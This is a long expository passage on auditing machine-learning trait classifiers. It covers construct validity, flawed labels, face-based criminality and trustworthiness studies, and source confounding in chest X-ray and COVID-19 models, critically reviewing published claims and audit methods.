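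Cronbach and Meehl then added more imaginary results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Ambition wouldn't explain the shock result and should have produced a correlation with career aims, so the anxiety interpretation becomes more plausible. The support comes from the whole pattern, including the correlations near zero. A classifier's AUC is comparable to the first correlation with sweating, without the later results.

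Cronbach and Meehl also warned that a correlation can be too high. Intelligence rises with age in childhood, but they would have suspected any test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because the scores of bright younger children should overlap with those of slower older ones. By the same reasoning, if a model separated introverts from extraverts almost perfectly using one photograph of each person, an auditor should check for data leakage.

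The psychologist Samuel Messick later argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two main threats to validity that he named. Construct under-representation means that a measure leaves out part of the trait it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than that trait. The second threat can arise in the tests the paper studies, which assess how well people work with an AI assistant. A candidate who pastes the task into the assistant and sends back its answer may score as well as a skilled user, although the score then reflects the AI's ability rather than the candidate's.

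A classifier that scores extraversion from a photograph could have both problems. It might respond to smiling and miss whether the person seeks company or talks to strangers, and it might also respond to the height of the camera, which has no obvious place in the construct. Peh and colleagues also describe Michael Kane's later approach, which treats validation as a chain of inferences. For a face classifier used in hiring, the chain would run from one picture to a score, from that score to the scores of the applicant's other pictures, from those to behaviour at work, and finally to a decision. Most published evidence concerns the first link.

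In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into computing. They call the recorded stand-in for a construct its operationalization, and they trace many harms blamed on unfair algorithms to a mismatch between the construct and its operationalization. Many American school districts, for example, judge teachers' effectiveness by changes in students' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into components, including content validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises as whether the operationalization captures every relevant aspect of the construct. This directly checks for Messick's under-representation. Seven years after Jacobs and Wallach's paper, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes construct validity as having received limited attention in AI evaluation.

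### Self-reports, impressions and records

Messick's threats apply to labels as well as to scores, and the auditor should check the labels first, because more training data cannot repair a fault that every label shares. Jacobs and Wallach show why with the simple case of height. They write a measurement as

ĥ = h + ε

where h is the true height and ε the error. With a decent ruler the errors are random, and they cancel out over many measurements. Heights on dating websites behave differently. Men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. Suppose somebody trained a model to estimate height from dating photographs. The model would learn to add a little extra for men, and the accuracy test would reward it for doing so, since the test labels contain the same exaggeration.

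**Self-reports** record what people are willing to state about themselves in a particular setting. Personality questionnaires are self-reports, although researchers sometimes present them as objective. Kachur and colleagues, quoted by Andrews and colleagues, trained a network to predict personality scores from faces. They wrote that they had "circumvented the reliability limitations of human raters", even though the scores came from people rating themselves.

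**Observers' impressions** record how a person strikes other people. Cronbach and Meehl give a good reason to doubt that even an expert's impression is a gold standard. They imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity", based on whether patients count the dots in a drawing, against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist says that the man was rather easygoing, but that he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and this decided the rating. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so when the test and the rating disagree, we can't assume the test is wrong.

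**Institutional records** show what an organisation did or noticed. The makers of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts, define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the label depends on the police as well as the defendant. Even accurate records can be misinterpreted. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up each claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period and treated the total as a monthly wage. According to Jacobs and Wallach, somebody paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, although both payments were recorded correctly.

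Some labels have no documented origin. Kabir and colleagues reported 89.5% accuracy at sorting faces into normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal, but did not explain how they had decided which face belonged in which category. Andrews and colleagues infer that the labels were search terms typed into an image search, which would mean that the "autism" label recorded what the search engine returned for that word. They also say that all the faces shown as examples of autism belong to people with chromosomal disorders.

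A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the label. Let a be the correlation between the score and the label, and b the correlation between the label and the trait. The correlation between the score and the trait can then lie anywhere between these limits:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The lower limit is above zero only if a² + b² is greater than 1. So if a score has a correlation of 0.4 with a questionnaire, the questionnaire must have a correlation of at least 0.92 with the trait for the arithmetic alone to guarantee that the score and the trait are positively correlated. Researchers usually hope that whatever else affects the score is unrelated to the trait. In that case the correlation between score and trait is ab, which is 0.28 when a = 0.4 and b = 0.7. But this is an assumption about confounds, which are the subject of the dispute, and b can't be measured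 directly when the trait can't be observed.

### Trustworthy faces and trusting societies

A study of old portraits shows what happens when researchers forget which kind of label they have. In *Tracking historical changes in perceived trustworthiness in Western Europe*, Safra, Chevallier and colleagues (2020) wanted to know whether Europeans had come to trust one another more since 1500. They could not survey people from past centuries, so they trained an algorithm to rate painted faces. Software measured the movement of facial muscles, such as those that produce a smile, and the algorithm learned to convert these measurements into a trustworthiness score. Its training examples were computer-generated faces that psychologists had designed to look more or less trustworthy.

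On generated faces held out from training, the scores correlated at 0.85 with the intended level. On photographs of real people, they correlated at only 0.22 with human ratings. Safra and colleagues then scored 1,962 portraits from the National Portrait Gallery in London and 4,106 from an online collection covering 19 countries. The scores rose slightly over the centuries in both collections.

The article's title and abstract originally used "trustworthiness" rather than "perceived trustworthiness", and the abstract linked the rise to falling violence and growing democracy. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, replied that the algorithm imitates an observer's impression of a face, while the conclusion is about how people behaved. A person can smile while in discomfort or to deceive. Spanton and Guest also pointed out that the article contained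 no primary analysis of violence. The link with democracy was not significant in one collection, and in the other it disappeared once the analysis controlled for time.

The weak correlation with human ratings strengthens their objection. By the formula above, a score that correlates at 0.22 with human impressions is certain to correlate positively with real trustworthiness only if those impressions correlate with real trustworthiness at about 0.98, which is higher than anyone believes.

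Spanton and Guest also call the algorithm an automated form of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the body. This comparison is less convincing, because physiognomists traditionally looked for character in the fixed form of the face and set aside passing expressions, whereas this algorithm works mainly from smiles and brows. The mismatch between label and conclusion would be just as serious if the algorithm had nothing in common with physiognomy.

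In their *Author Correction* (September 2022), Safra, Chevallier and colleagues replaced "trustworthiness" with "perceived trustworthiness" throughout. They also removed the references to violence and democracy from the abstract and acknowledged that the trend might hold only for the wealthy people who had their portraits painted. The label is now named correctly, but they draw almost the same inference from it, still describing their results in the corrected article as "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust".

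They do offer some evidence to connect the two. They scored 2,277 selfies from six cities and found higher scores where people reported more trust in surveys. But the survey figures are national, so there are only six of them, however many selfies were scored. Six data points can't support much once the analysis also adjusts for each city's latitude and longitude.

A narrower claim fits the data better. *Using portraits to quantify the changes of generalized social trust* (Guillou, Safra and Baumard, 2023) treats portraits as impression management, in which sitters choose how they want others to see them. On this reading, rising scores mean that people cared more about looking trustworthy. The paper tests the idea on 966 portraits of European sovereigns, which keeps the sitters' social position roughly constant. This claim at least concerns something that portraits can show, but it also needs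 to be tested against a rival explanation, because a changing fashion for painting smiles could produce the same trend.

Chen and colleagues, whose Myers-Briggs model appeared earlier, claim to infer only "apparent" personality, so they avoid the original mistake in the portrait study. Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, already describes "apparent personality analysis" as the name of a research field. But Chen and colleagues still claim slightly more than the labels support. They say they model first impressions formed from the face alone, but the faces come from collections dominated by celebrities. People who vote on a film star's personality have probably seen the star's films and interviews, so their votes may record a public reputation rather than a first impression.

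Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the score to build a first profile of a stranger and choose its style of conversation. This use brings back the problem that the word "apparent" was meant to remove, because it helps the stranger only if the score reflects something true about them. The robot will automate a prejudice if the score instead reflects how others tend to see such a face.

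### Can accuracy confirm a theory?

Andrews and colleagues make the broadest case against reading explanations into accuracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. All data contain patterns, some from the world and some from the way people collected and labelled the data. A model that stays accurate on new examples has found a robust pattern.
2. What the model predicts is the judgment of whoever supplied the labels.
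3. Many different causes could explain any one pattern.
4. To choose between them, researchers need evidence that rules out the rivals and evidence that they have measured the right construct. For a biological cause, they need biological evidence of the mechanism.
5. The face studies provide neither, and treat accuracy itself as the confirmation.
6. The accuracy therefore gives no support to their explanations.

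The criticism that researchers treat accuracy as confirmation is fair, and it applies to more than the 2017 study. Wu and Zhang reported 89.5% accuracy at telling convicted Chinese men from others in fewer than 2,000 identity photographs. They wrote that it would be hard to find a more convincing test of the link between faces and behaviour than a classifier's success rate.

Two of the premises are too strong, however. It is true of personality votes that the model predicts somebody's judgment, but a model trained on heights that a nurse measured would be predicting a measurement. And the demand for biological evidence would rule out good reasoning from observation. Andrews and colleagues themselves note that Newton could not experiment on the solar system. Observations can support a theory when the theory leads people to expect them and its rivals don't. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

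odds on the theory after the result = odds before × P(result if the theory is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives the hormone theory a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the theory is true, a classifier will almost certainly beat guessing on dating photographs, say with probability 0.99. But gay and straight people also present themselves differently, so the classifier would probably beat guessing even if the theory were false, say with probability 0.95. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, 1.04, raises the reader's 20% to about 21%. Now suppose that researchers scan heads in three dimensions and find the jaw difference that the theory predicts. If that result had a probability of 0.8 under the theory and 0.1 without it, the 20% would rise to 67%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that a classifier's accuracy supports a theory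 to the extent that it would be surprising if the theory were false. How high the accuracy is matters much less.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a case in which prediction grew into a theory. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings agreed with those judgments. Unlike touch, the thermometer gave different observers the same reading, and samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading each time. Physicists eventually worked out why heat makes mercury expand. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch. A trait classifier that predicts its labels has completed only the first of these steps. Its score would improve on the questionnaire that supplied the labels only if it related to people's later behaviour more regularly than the questionnaire does.

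Twin studies can provide evidence about the causes of sexual orientation without a classifier, and they can support conclusions that dating photographs can't. Andrews and colleagues cite a study in which 52% of gay men's identical twin brothers were also gay, compared with 22% of fraternal twins and 11% of genetically unrelated brothers. Fraternal twins also share a womb, so prenatal hormones can't be the whole explanation, though they may be one cause among several.

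The charge of circularity is harder to accept, because a classifier can separate two groups of faces that have the same average femininity score. Andrews and colleagues object that once a classifier can separate gay faces from straight ones, a difference in the femininity scores from Wang and Kosinski's gender network follows automatically. Let δ be the difference between the average embeddings of gay and straight men, and suppose the femininity score multiplies the embedding by a list of weights w. The difference in average femininity is then w·δ, which can be positive, negative or zero however easy the groups are to separate. If gay and straight men differed only in how often they wore glasses, and glasses were equally common among men and women, the average femininity scores would match.

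A weaker version of the objection does succeed. Makeup and hair also affect the femininity score, so the score shares some confounds with the classifier it was supposed to check. The check is a real test because the classifier could have failed it, but passing it provides little evidence about bone structure.

### A mechanism whose premise failed

An auditor can sometimes test the cause claim without examining the model, because the cause depends on a simple fact about bodies. The facial width-to-height ratio is the distance between the cheekbones divided by a height, such as the distance from the upper lip to the brow. Early studies reported that men with a high ratio were more aggressive in sport and in laboratory tasks. The usual explanation was that evolution had favoured relatively wide faces in men, partly as a signal of threat to rivals. If so, men should have a higher ratio than women.

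An early study by Kramer, Jones and Ward (2012), *A Lack of Sexual Dimorphism in Width-to-Height Ratio in White European Faces*, used photographs, three-dimensional scans and direct measurement, and found no difference between the sexes. Later studies disagreed, partly because researchers measured the height of the face in different ways, which gave them several chances to find a difference. In October 2025, *Updating evidence on facial metrics*, by Jones, Kordsmeyer and colleagues, analysed five versions of the ratio together, using 1,949 laboratory photographs of people facing the camera with neutral expressions and adjusting for body height and weight.

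Men's ratio was lower than women's by 0.037 on average, with a 94% probability that the true difference lay between 0.021 and 0.051. Jones and colleagues call this unimportant because, by their estimate, changing a camera's focal length can shift the ratio by around 0.5. The difference seems more important in their own simulation. When they simulated men and women of the same height and weight, the man had the higher ratio only 32% of the time, so a rule that picked the higher ratio as the woman's would have an AUC of 68%. Whether the difference is large enough to matter depends on which comparison is used, but men don't have the higher ratio in either, so the evolutionary explanation loses its premise that they do.

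This result does not bear on the prediction claim, because Jones and colleagues did not measure anyone's aggression, although the headline of a news report on the study, *A popular facial metric for predicting male aggression fails a major test* (Petrova, 2026), could suggest otherwise. The ratio may still predict aggression among men through its link with weight. Heavier people had higher ratios, by 0.048 for each standard deviation of weight, which is more than the whole difference between the sexes. If bigger men are more aggressive, the ratio could predict aggression without being a signal of anything.

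Face width on its own does differ between men and women. Caton and Dixson (2022), in *Beyond facial width-to-height ratios*, found that men's faces were 1.39 standard deviations wider, even after adjusting for 92 other body measurements. Jones and colleagues found a difference of about half a standard deviation after adjusting for height and weight, and 1.9 in a smaller group of 305 people after adjusting for upper-body size. The last figure needs caution because all 148 women in that group came from one set of photographs and all 157 men from another, and the widths were measured within the images. If the photographers used different lenses or stood at different distances, that would account for part of the gap.

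## Checking whether the classes come from different kinds of images

Source confounding, the problem with Jones and colleagues' smaller group of photographs, also affects many trait classifiers. Designers collect images of people with the trait from one source and images of people without it from another, and the model becomes accurate by recognising the source. A source can be a website, a hospital, a make of camera or anything else that leaves its own traces in an image.

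### A 90% score with nothing to detect

Suppose a trait has no visible sign. A researcher collects 1,000 photographs from two websites, and people with the trait happen to be common on one and rare on the other. A model that recognises the website could then predict that a person has the trait whenever the photograph comes from the site where the trait is common.

| | With the trait | Without it | The rule's guess | Correct |
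|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A | 450 | 50 | Everyone has it | 450 |
| Website B | 50 | 450 | Nobody has it | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | | 900 |

The rule gives everyone from the same website the same score, yet it is right 90% of the time and has an AUC of 0.90. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same two websites would not reveal this. Calculating the AUC within each website would, because identical scores give an AUC of 0.5.

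An auditor can look for this problem as follows.

1. List where every image came from, including the website or institution, the camera, the file format and who chose the picture. Count how many people of each class each source supplied.
2. Train a model to predict the source, using images from one class only. Every image then has the same label, so if the model succeeds, the sources themselves must differ.
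3. Train the classifier again on the background or the border alone. Success proves that there is a signal outside the face, as it did for sexual orientation. Failure proves little, because lighting and compression affect the face too.
4. Make source and label independent. In the example, the auditor could test on 50 people from each of the four groups. Calculating the AUC separately within each website serves the same purpose and uses all 1,000 photographs.
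5. Test the unchanged model on images from an institution that supplied none of the training data.

If each class comes from its own source, predicting the source across the whole dataset is the same task as predicting the label, so the auditor has to work within one class. The auditor also can't balance the test set, because two of the four combinations of class and source contain no images.

### Criminality from faces

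In the two best-known studies of criminality and faces, the pictures of criminals and non-criminals came from entirely separate sources. One is the study of Chinese identity photographs, which Wu and Zhang (2016) reprinted in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. It used pictures of 1,856 men aged 18 to 55. The 1,126 pictures of non-criminals came from the web, mostly from the sites of organisations like law firms and estate agents. Of the 730 pictures of criminals, 330 came from wanted notices published by Chinese authorities, and one city's police department supplied the rest. The best of the four models, a neural network, had the 89.5% accuracy mentioned earlier and an AUC of 0.954. Labelling every man a non-criminal would have been 61% accurate.

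*Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* (Hashemi and Hall, 2020) reported 97% accuracy on 10,000 pictures. Half were mugshots of arrested people from a database of the American standards agency NIST, and half came from five research collections of faces. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) listed the differences that matched the label exactly. The mugshots were printed photographs that NIST had digitised with one model of camera, and they were grey from the start and stored in a format that loses no detail. The other pictures were taken of live people with various cameras, and were colour JPEG files until Hashemi and Hall converted them to grey.

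Hashemi and Hall knew that the sources differed, but wrote that this "might have slightly contributed" to the result. Their data don't support the word "slightly", since a model that recognised only the source could have scored 100%. Their *Retraction Note* (Hashemi and Hall, 2020) explains that they later withdrew the article because they had not sought approval from an ethics committee, and doesn't mention the sources of the images.

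To show how easy the task is, Bowyer and colleagues took 1,721 mugshots from the NIST database and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. They reduced each picture to counts of how often its edges run in each direction, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of the pictures. It labelled 95.86% of the rest correctly. They then ran the same classifier on 689 faces from a third collection, FERET, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It labelled 63% of those faces criminal.

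This demonstration shows that a much cruder model can get nearly the same accuracy from a similar pair of collections and then fail badly on a third, though it doesn't prove that Hashemi and Hall's network used the source of the images. Neither criminality study included a test like the FERET one. Wu and Zhang came close when they photographed ten Chinese students four times each and ran the pictures through their classifiers. They reported that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time, but not how many of the students the classifiers had labelled criminal.

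### What Wu and Zhang replied

Wu and Zhang's reply to earlier critics predates Bowyer and colleagues' paper but discusses many of the same issues. Wu and Zhang stressed that the criminals' pictures were ordinary government-issued portraits, not mugshots, and that the other pictures were not selfies. The two sets are therefore more alike than mugshots and selfies would be, but the reply also confirms that a government office took one set and that employers took most of the other for their websites.

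Wu and Zhang also pointed to their precautions. They had cropped out clothing and background, matched the spread of brightness across all the pictures, smoothed away traces of compression, and added random noise to hide any signature of the camera. With the strongest noise, the network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%, still well above 61%. This is fair evidence that the network didn't depend entirely on faint camera traces. But noise doesn't hide a smile or a tilted head, and these may also differ between police photos and photos from company websites.

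Their other main defence was to give the faces random labels and train the models again. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two sets could explain the original result. This is a good test for overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples, but it can't detect source confounding, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the source as well as with crime. A more useful test would have been to train a model to separate the wanted notices from the city police department's pictures. All those men were labelled "criminal", so high accuracy would have suggested that the classifiers could recognise where a picture came from.

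*Criminal machine learning*, another case study from the Calling Bullshit course, proposed that people smiled more in the noncriminal photos. Wu and Zhang had found that the criminals had a more curved upper lip and a smaller angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. A smile straightens the lip and widens the angle, and people usually look pleasant in pictures meant to promote a business. The averages and variances that Wu and Zhang report for the angle correspond to an AUC of about 0.70, by the formula used earlier for normal curves. This one measurement, which changes with a smile, would therefore account for much of their result, but not all of it.

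Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for obvious expressions, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed rather than smiling. Being relaxed in front of a camera is also temporary, so this answer doesn't support the claim about facial structure, though it may reflect a real cultural difference in how people read faces. More importantly, they conceded that they had no data to control for social class, and that they expected their classifiers to become less accurate if somebody did control for it.

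### Designs that would be more convincing

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper whose labels coincide completely with different sources. The rule would also have caught a problem in KinFaceW-II, a collection for testing whether computers can recognise relatives. Its makers had cropped both faces of each related pair from the same photograph. Lopez and colleagues showed that comparing the colours of two pictures, without analysing the faces, identified relatives better than several published algorithms. But the imaginary dataset with the 90% score would pass the rule, because both websites supplied some people of each class.

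Bowyer and colleagues suggest that anyone who still wants to study criminality compare pairs of identical twins in which only one has a criminal record, or similar-looking people cropped from one group photograph. They also want the test images kept secret, so that researchers can't adjust a model until it happens to do well on them. They mention one study that took all its photographs from the same source. It used human judges instead of a classifier, and the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

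They doubt that even a careful study could succeed. They imagine pictures of one man taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. Whichever picture the designer first labels "criminal", the label implies something implausible, such as that a conviction changes a face. This is a strong argument against treating criminality as something visible in a face, but it doesn't show that faces can't predict convictions. For example, men are convicted more often than women, and sex is usually visible, so a classifier could do better than chance on a group of men and women even if all the photographs came from one camera.

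### Pneumonia and the hospital

Medical scans allow a more exact test because researchers can compare hospitals that each have patients with and without a disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

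A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on test data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the two hospitals' images with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. For a rule that only sorts patients into two groups, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between those shares, which is about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues then trained a neural network on X-rays from both hospitals. The results show how much the choice of test set matters.

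| Test images for the model trained on both hospitals | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, absent from training | 0.815 |

The model did much worse within either hospital than in the top row, so much of the 0.931 came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. The Indiana result of 0.815 is roughly in line with the results within each hospital. It is also slightly higher than the 0.756 and 0.725 that models trained on Mount Sinai or the NIH alone achieved there, so combining the hospitals did not obviously make the model worse, though it did make the internal test misleading. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

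To test whether the difference between hospitals caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but they varied the rate at each hospital. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

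Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Covering the metal token would not have prevented this, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Images from a single hospital can also come from different sources. A network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only after looking through the images by hand.

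### COVID-19 and the collapse at new hospitals

Many researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 from X-rays repeated the design of the criminality studies, taking images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) tested three such models, and all had AUCs above 0.93 on test images from COVIDx, a popular public dataset. The models did clearly worse on outside data, and they could not tell realistic cases apart on X-rays from a hospital.

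DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated why in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). They built a dataset in the usual way, taking 408 positive images from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A network trained on these images did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, whose positive and negative cases came from the same region, also did well on new images from their own source and poorly on images from elsewhere, so choosing sources that seem similar is not enough to prevent the problem.

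Accuracy may fall at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut, such as doctors there labeling cases differently or seeing milder ones. X-rays printed in scientific articles probably show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in accuracy remained, and simpler networks did no better.

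DeGrave and colleagues also found one of the shortcuts, the letter that technicians put on an X-ray to mark the left or right side. The style of the letter differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned to the negative image rose about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This example involves only one pair of images, but the change was too large to dismiss.

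### Newer medical models

Networks can identify which dataset a medical image came from even after the images have been carefully prepared. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 chest X-rays from each of four public datasets, converted them to the same size and file format, and trained networks to identify each image's dataset. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time. On images cropped to the lungs with the top corners covered, the best network had an F1 score of 99.28%, a measure that accounts for both missed images and false matches. With everything except the heart and lungs removed, it scored 98.96%.

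The network still scored 88.62% when Dack and Dai replaced each X-ray with thin white outlines of the organs. Outlines contain no brightness or texture from the scanner, so this result may reflect how patients stood, or how old or ill they were. A network may therefore identify an X-ray's source without detecting a fault in the equipment. Its success also doesn't show that a model trained to detect disease uses the source, because that also depends on how closely source and disease are linked.

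Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network to detect disease on each of the same four datasets and found that performance fell substantially on the other three. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) summarised the study as showing that the datasets, rather than the design of the network, cause most of the failures. The largest falls were in F1 and another measure that depends on how common a disease is, so different base rates may explain some of them. Two radiologists also disagreed with many of the labels they reviewed, and a model that had learned one dataset's labelling mistakes would lose accuracy on another.

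Better data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one particular shortcut. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A dataset that passes these tests could still contain shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised that every institution in a study should collect both positive and negative cases. That advice would apply equally to studies of faces.

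### Confounds that every source shares

Even a model that passes all five steps may be using the wrong feature, because some confounds are the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as those in the training data. If men are more likely to test positive at every hospital, a model can gain accuracy by recognising sex without detecting any sign of infection. The performance that survived their external test may therefore come partly from shortcuts. Similarly, a difference in how often two groups wear makeup could persist across dating sites.

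Chest drains are the clearest medical example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Because hospitals everywhere use this treatment, a model that detects the tube could do well in repeated external tests. Zech and colleagues point out that it might fail in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung have not yet been treated and the diagnosis matters most. Testing at more hospitals would expose the problem only if some of the patients had a collapsed lung and no tube.

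## Removing cues and comparing the model with simpler ones

Tests at new sites can't expose a confound that every site shares, so the auditor has to remove the suspected cue or measure how much of the classifier's performance it could explain. Four tests do this, and each supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it.

| Test | What a result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
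| Simple model on named cues | If its AUC matches the full model's, those cues are enough to produce that AUC | Whether the full model uses them |
| Same kind of model with part of the input masked or blurred | The visible remainder is enough for the accuracy that is left | Whether the full model used that remainder |
| Photographs taken under standard conditions | Cues that the photographer held constant did not produce the accuracy | Which of the remaining differences did, and what caused them |
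| Negative control, a label that the input should not be able to carry | If the model predicts it, the dataset offers indirect routes from image to label | Whether the trait classifier takes the same routes |

Researchers have applied most of these tests to political orientation, so it is the main case here.

### A simple model on named cues

The auditor measures the suspected cues in each picture, fits a regression on those measurements alone, and compares its AUC with the full model's. In Kosinski's 2021 study, the measured cues together reached 59%, compared with 73% for the full model. Expression alone reached 57%, and facial hair and glasses each reached 51–52%.

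By the calculation applied earlier to femininity scores, removing a set of independent cues with an AUC of 59% would lower 73% only to about 71.5%. But 59% is a minimum for what self-presentation could contribute, because it depends on which cues Kosinski measured and how well. The Face++ software measured expression and pose, and its measurements had an average correlation of 0.72 with two human assistants' rankings. The five expressions were sadness, disgust, anger, surprise and fear, so the regression had no direct measure of smiling. It also had no direct measure of makeup, lighting or distance to the camera.

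The simpler model in a comparison doesn't have to use the image. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) showed that notes from a patient's earlier hospital stays often predict the disease labels on a later X-ray. A network that reads the X-ray should therefore have to outperform a model that uses only those notes before anyone concludes that it detects the disease. The paper also cites a model for detecting hip fractures that did no better than guessing once researchers controlled for factors such as the type of scanner.

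### Why accuracy after masking can mislead

An auditor can mask part of each picture and train a new model on the masked pictures. The new model's accuracy shows how much the visible part reveals about the label. The auditor can also test the original model on the masked pictures without retraining it. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the original model depends on the hidden part, but the output may also change simply because the training data contained nothing like a grey rectangle over the mouth.

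When an auditor removes a cue and trains a new model, the new model's accuracy doesn't show which cues the original model used. Suppose that in a sample of politicians every right-wing candidate wears a collar and smiles, and every left-wing candidate does neither. A model that uses only the collar is right every time. If the auditor crops out the collars and trains a new model, it will also be right every time, because it can use the smiles, which the original model ignored.

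Language researchers have tested this with a task called natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the hypotheses for one standard dataset had habits of wording that give away the answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model was right 70% of the time when it saw only the hypothesis, and 91% of the time when it saw both sentences. Other researchers had taken high accuracy from the hypothesis alone as a sign that models given both sentences do not really use the premise.

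Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the premises of 300 examples so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a crude word-counting model had got right. A full model that used only the hypothesis would have kept giving the old answer. The full model they tested gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, but in only 42% for the sixth. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full models do rely on the giveaway wording. A high score from part of the input is therefore a reason to examine the full model, but it doesn't show whether the full model relies on that part alone.

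A mask also removes a whole area of a picture, which may contain several features. *Mask of Truth* describes networks trained on medical images with different parts hidden. The AUCs gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but showed no sign of them for the eye photographs that doctors use to detect glaucoma. However, a network can still rely on the wrong feature within the correct region. Faces have the same problem, because a mask can't hide a smile without also hiding the mouth and lower cheeks.

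### Collars and smiles in Danish elections

In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) used about 3,300 photographs of candidates in Denmark's 2017 local elections to train separate networks for men and women to predict whether a candidate's party was on the left or the right. They cropped the photographs around the face and converted them to greyscale, because Danes associate the left with red and the right with blue.

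These precautions weren't enough. Heat maps suggested that the network for men was responding to shirt collars, so Rasmussen and colleagues cropped the men's pictures again to show only the face and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell from 65% to 61%, where guessing would get 50%. The non-facial areas therefore seem to have added about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. This estimate is rough because the test sets held only about 490 men and women in total, so the four-point drop could be partly luck. The women's network also scored 61%. On members of the Danish parliament, the same networks scored 57% for men and 61% for women.

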